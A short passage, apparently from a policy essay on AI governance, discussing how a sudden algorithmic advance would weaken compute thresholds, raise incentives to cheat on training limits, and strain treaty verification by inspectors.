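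A sudden advance would probably increase the fear of losing the lead, and tighter export controls would be an easy response. The advance would also increase the gain from cheating, so inspectors would have to detect violations sooner. If it came from a better algorithm, it could make the compute threshold useless. For example, if training took a tenth of the computation, a model that now requires 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, and many more data centres would be large enough to carry out a forbidden training run in secret.

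A sudden advance in AI would not recall published model weights, change the voting rules of a consensus body, or produce millions of chips with trustworthy counters in time for the negotiations. If a startling model appeared in 2027, inspectors would have to rely mainly on site visits, power readings, interviews, informants and satellite images. These might be enough to police a cap on very large data centres, but probably not a ban on training runs that need only a few hundred chips.
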